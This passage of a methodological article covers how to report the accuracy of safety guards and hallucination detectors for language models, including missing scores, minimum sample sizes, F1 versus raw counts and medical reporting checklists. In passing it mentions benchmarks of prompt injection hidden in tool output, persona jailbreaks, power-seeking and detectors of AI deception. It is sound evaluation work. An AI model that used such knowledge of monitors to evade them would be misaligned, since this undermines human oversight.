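- Confidence intervals come from resampling groups of items that share a source, such as all responses to one forbidden prompt.

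The rule for abstentions matches a chatbot that sends a response whenever its guard gives no verdict. It is not the strictest rule possible, because a detector can raise its F1 by abstaining on harmless responses it would otherwise have flagged. If the example guard abstained on r7, its only false alarm, F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.857. If it instead abstained on r9, a harmful response it correctly flagged, F1 would fall to 0.571.

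Resampling by source matters because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Twelve responses to three prompts therefore contain less information than twelve responses to twelve prompts, and a confidence interval that treats the responses as independent is too narrow.

### Does 90% coverage protect an AUROC?

Suppose Jev has an AUROC of 0.886, its median in the study, on a benchmark where 10% of each class has no score. By the formula for missing scores, the lowest possible AUROC on all rows is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.886 = 0.72, and the highest is 0.72 + 0.19 = 0.91. The benchmark would pass the 90% rule, even though Jev could be anything from a mediocre detector to a very good one on it.

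The range can be much wider, because the rule applies to all items together. InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks hidden in tool output, has 136 items, of which 17 are positive. A method could fail on 13 items and still have 90.4% coverage. If all 13 were positive and the method's AUROC on the other 123 were 0.988, as Jev's was, its AUROC on all 136 could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.00.

These are worst cases, and the 90% minimum prevents a method from answering only the easiest half of a benchmark. But 90% is a convention, and meeting it doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Fitting the question's wording to each benchmark raised Jev's AUROC by a median of 0.006, and a method that barely met the minimum could easily gain or lose more than that from its missing scores. Keeping the possible range within about 0.02 requires 99% coverage in each class.

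### How many examples are enough?

The minimum of five excludes six of the 44 benchmarks. One has 60 positives and no negatives, and another has 50 negatives and no positives. A third, a set of persona jailbreaks, has one positive among 100 responses. Jev's AUROC and F1 on it are both exactly 1.

With one positive and 99 negatives, AUROC depends only on where the positive ranks. A detector with random scores has a 10% chance of reaching at least 0.90 and a 1% chance of reaching 1. A recall of one out of one has a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1. "Jev flagged the one harmful response and none of the 99 others" describes this evidence better than an AUROC of 1 and an F1 of 1.

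A minimum of five is still low. With five positives and 95 negatives, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.13, so it can reach about 0.76 by chance. InstrumentalEval, a test for power-seeking behaviour, met this minimum with nine positives among 31 items, and Jev's AUROC of 0.861 has a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.98. But the study's median AUROC was still 0.886 when Guo and colleagues kept only benchmarks with at least 20 items in the smaller class.

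The minimum number of positives depends on the purpose. Twenty may be enough to show that a detector is better than chance but far too few to choose between two good ones. Before it collects the responses, the company should decide how wide an interval it can accept.

### Comparing detectors on the same rows

Suppose the example guard runs twice on the ten responses, and the scores for r6 and r9 are lost in the second run. Its AUROC is 0.917 in the first run and 1.0 in the second. On the eight responses scored both times, the AUROC is 1.0 in both runs, as expected for the same guard.

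Comparisons between detectors should use only the rows that all of them scored, and should report how many rows of each class were excluded. With many detectors, this can exclude much of the data. If nine detectors each fail on a random 5% of the rows, independently of one another, only about 63% of the rows have all nine scores. Comparing two detectors at a time keeps more rows, and the range of values each detector's metric could take if the excluded rows had been scored shows whether those rows could reverse the ranking.

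A report on a system that may decline to answer should also give the share of cases it answered. In one test by Santra and colleagues, a language model predicted bail decisions with 54.84% accuracy. Reversing the answers that the detector considered wrong raised accuracy to 74.85%, and letting the system decline to answer raised it to 84.52%. The last two figures can't be compared without the share of cases answered.

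*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) compares nine detectors fairly. Five models that accept both images and text answered 12 questions about each of 366 endoscopy images, 4,392 questions in all. For each model and question, all nine detectors were tested on the same main response with the same label. The labels came from GREEN, a model that compares a response with an expert's answer, and a response counted as hallucinated if its GREEN score was below 1.

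ReXTrust, a classifier trained on the models' internal states, had the highest AUROC for every target model, from 0.799 to 0.930. Its lead over the next best detector ranged from 0.095 to 0.335. A paired permutation test, which randomly swaps two detectors' results on the same question, gave p-values below 0.001.

That test treated all 4,392 questions as independent, although each image accounts for 12 of them. Swapping whole images would have been more consistent with how Lawal and colleagues trained ReXTrust, since they kept questions about the same image together. In the worst case, the standard errors would be about 3.5 times as large, but the smallest lead would still be more than three standard errors, so ReXTrust's advantage on these labels is secure.

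The labels are a more serious concern because GREEN labelled both ReXTrust's training data and the test responses. Part of ReXTrust's lead may therefore come from predicting GREEN's mistakes. The eight untrained detectors didn't have this advantage, and testing every detector on the same rows doesn't remove it.

The study also gives an example of how to handle an AUROC below 0.5. RadFlag, which checks whether a response agrees with other samples from the same model, had an AUROC of 0.370 on MedGemma-4B. There were too many rows for chance to explain a value this low, so it's worth checking whether the score was reversed. But two other detectors based on repeated samples were also near 0.40 on that model, and RadFlag was above 0.5 on MedGemma-27B. A more likely explanation is that MedGemma-4B repeated its wrong answers more consistently than its right ones. Lawal and colleagues call this kind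 of failure confident confabulation, and they left the scores below 0.5 unchanged.

### Comparing results across target models

All five models in the endoscopy study answered the same questions, but each wrote its own responses and made its own mistakes, so the labels and base rates differ between models. The share of hallucinated responses ranged from 44.1% for Lingshu-32B to 76.5% for MedGemma-4B. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.61 for Lingshu-32B and 0.87 for MedGemma-4B.

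AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, but it still changes with the responses being scored. A detector that uses the highest uncertainty at any token had an AUROC of 0.595 on MedGemma-4B and 0.809 on MedGemma-27B. The ranking of detectors also changed, with SelfCheckGPT-NLI second behind ReXTrust on LLaVA-Med-7B, at 0.763, but last on Lingshu-32B, at 0.428.

An AUROC from this study therefore describes a detector together with a target model. The average over the five models is a fair summary of the study, but it wouldn't predict the result for a sixth. A higher AUROC also doesn't show that one model is safer than another, since a model can make more mistakes but ones that are easier to detect.

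### Why counts belong beside F1

Oblakov and colleagues got different F1 values from two evaluation programs for the same guard on the 945 Russian replies, 6.5% of which are harmful. The counts below follow from their published error rates.

| Program | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compare guards | 51 | 23 | 10 | 861 | 0.689 | 0.836 | 0.756 |
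| Used for internal tests | 50 | 38 | 11 | 846 | 0.568 | 0.820 | 0.671 |

The counts show that nearly all of the drop from 0.756 to 0.671 comes from the extra false alarms. Recall hardly changed, and accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 94.8%. Without the counts, a reader could conclude from the drop that the guard is much worse.

On a set of 6,355 disguised requests, 43% of them harmful, the two programs differed by 25 false alarms and 15 misses. F1 was 0.853 with one and 0.852 with the other. The differences partly offset each other and were small compared with the number of harmful requests, so F1 alone gives little idea of how many verdicts changed. Even the counts show only the net change. Comparing the stored verdicts row by row would show every verdict that changed.

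The choice of program could also change the guard's rank. Its 0.756 put it fourth among 15 guards on these replies. With 0.671, it would have ranked ninth at best in the same table, but that would compare results from different programs. Oblakov and colleagues avoid this by using one program for all comparisons between guards.

Counts also show when a guard gets a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. On XSafety, a set of safety prompts, three of the 35 guards had F1 scores of 0.960, 0.730 and 0.717 while wrongly flagging at least 97.5% of the harmless prompts. Among the 31 guards that wrongly flagged fewer than 95% of the harmless prompts, the highest F1 was 0.675.

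### What medical guidance asks for

Medical researchers have dealt with these problems for longer. Those who follow STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, are expected to explain how they handled missing data and indeterminate results, for both the test and the reference diagnosis. They are also expected to give a table of test results against diagnoses, which for a guard means the four counts. STARD-AI extends the checklist to tests that use AI.

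Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical AI and found that only F1 fails both of their criteria. The first is that a measure should reward correct probabilities. The second is that it should either measure only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility that accounts for the consequences of errors, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

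This advice assumes that the detector returns probabilities and that someone can put a value on its errors. Guards often return only verdicts, and their developers may not know how customers will use them. F1 can still help readers compare new results with older ones, but the counts and the threshold should be reported with it. Familiarity is a weak reason to make F1 the main result. Reinke and colleagues found that organisers of 24% of 138 image-analysis competitions chose metrics based on common practice, which was often poorly justified.

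### Do strict rules waste early evidence?

Researchers studying rare failures may object that these checks would keep them from reporting their results. A team whose detector caught all three of its confirmed cases of deception has learned something useful, and waiting for a hundred cases could take years.

The team can publish that result without an AUROC. Catching three out of three cases gives a recall of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1, and a few thousand honest responses can give a precise false positive rate. Counts are also easier to combine with later results. If another team catches four of six cases with the same detector, threshold and definition of deception, the combined result is seven of nine. Two AUROCs from such small sets can't be combined this way without the underlying scores. Similarly, Guo and colleagues publish results for the six benchmarks with too few examples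 but leave them out of the averages.

When some scores are missing, reporting a range for the metric preserves the evidence from the scores that remain. A range of 0.85 to 0.91 may be enough to justify further work, but with a range of 0.5 to 1, the team would need to recover the missing scores first. Ranges don't help when responses are simulated or labels are copied from prompts, because those rows contain no evidence about the detector's performance on the target model.

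### An example report

The company could report the ten-row test this way if the guard returned no score for r6 and r9. This assumes that the chatbot sends a response when the guard fails.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responses | Ten from the company's chatbot, in the version and settings that users receive |
| Labels | Human judgements of each response; positive means harmful |
| Matching | Ten unique identifiers; the text hashes agree for all eight scored responses |
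| Score and threshold | Higher means more harmful; flag at 0.5 or above, fixed before the test |
| Intended rows | 4 harmful, 6 harmless |
| Rows with scores | 2 of 4 harmful, 6 of 6 harmless |
| Counts on scored rows | TP 2, FP 1, FN 0, TN 5 |
| False positive rate | 1/6, or 0.17 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.56) |
| Guard's recall | Between 2/4 and 4/4, depending on the missing scores |
| AUROC | No single value; possible range 0.50 to 1.00 |
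| Guard's F1 | No single value; possible range 0.571 to 0.889 |
| F1 of the whole system | 0.571, with both unscored responses counted as misses |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.571 |
| Decision | Do not compute AUROC or the guard's F1; recover the two scores and collect more harmful responses |

Recovering the two scores would restore the AUROC of 0.917 and the F1 of 0.75. But the table would still have only four harmful responses, below the minimum of five in RLCDAlignBench.
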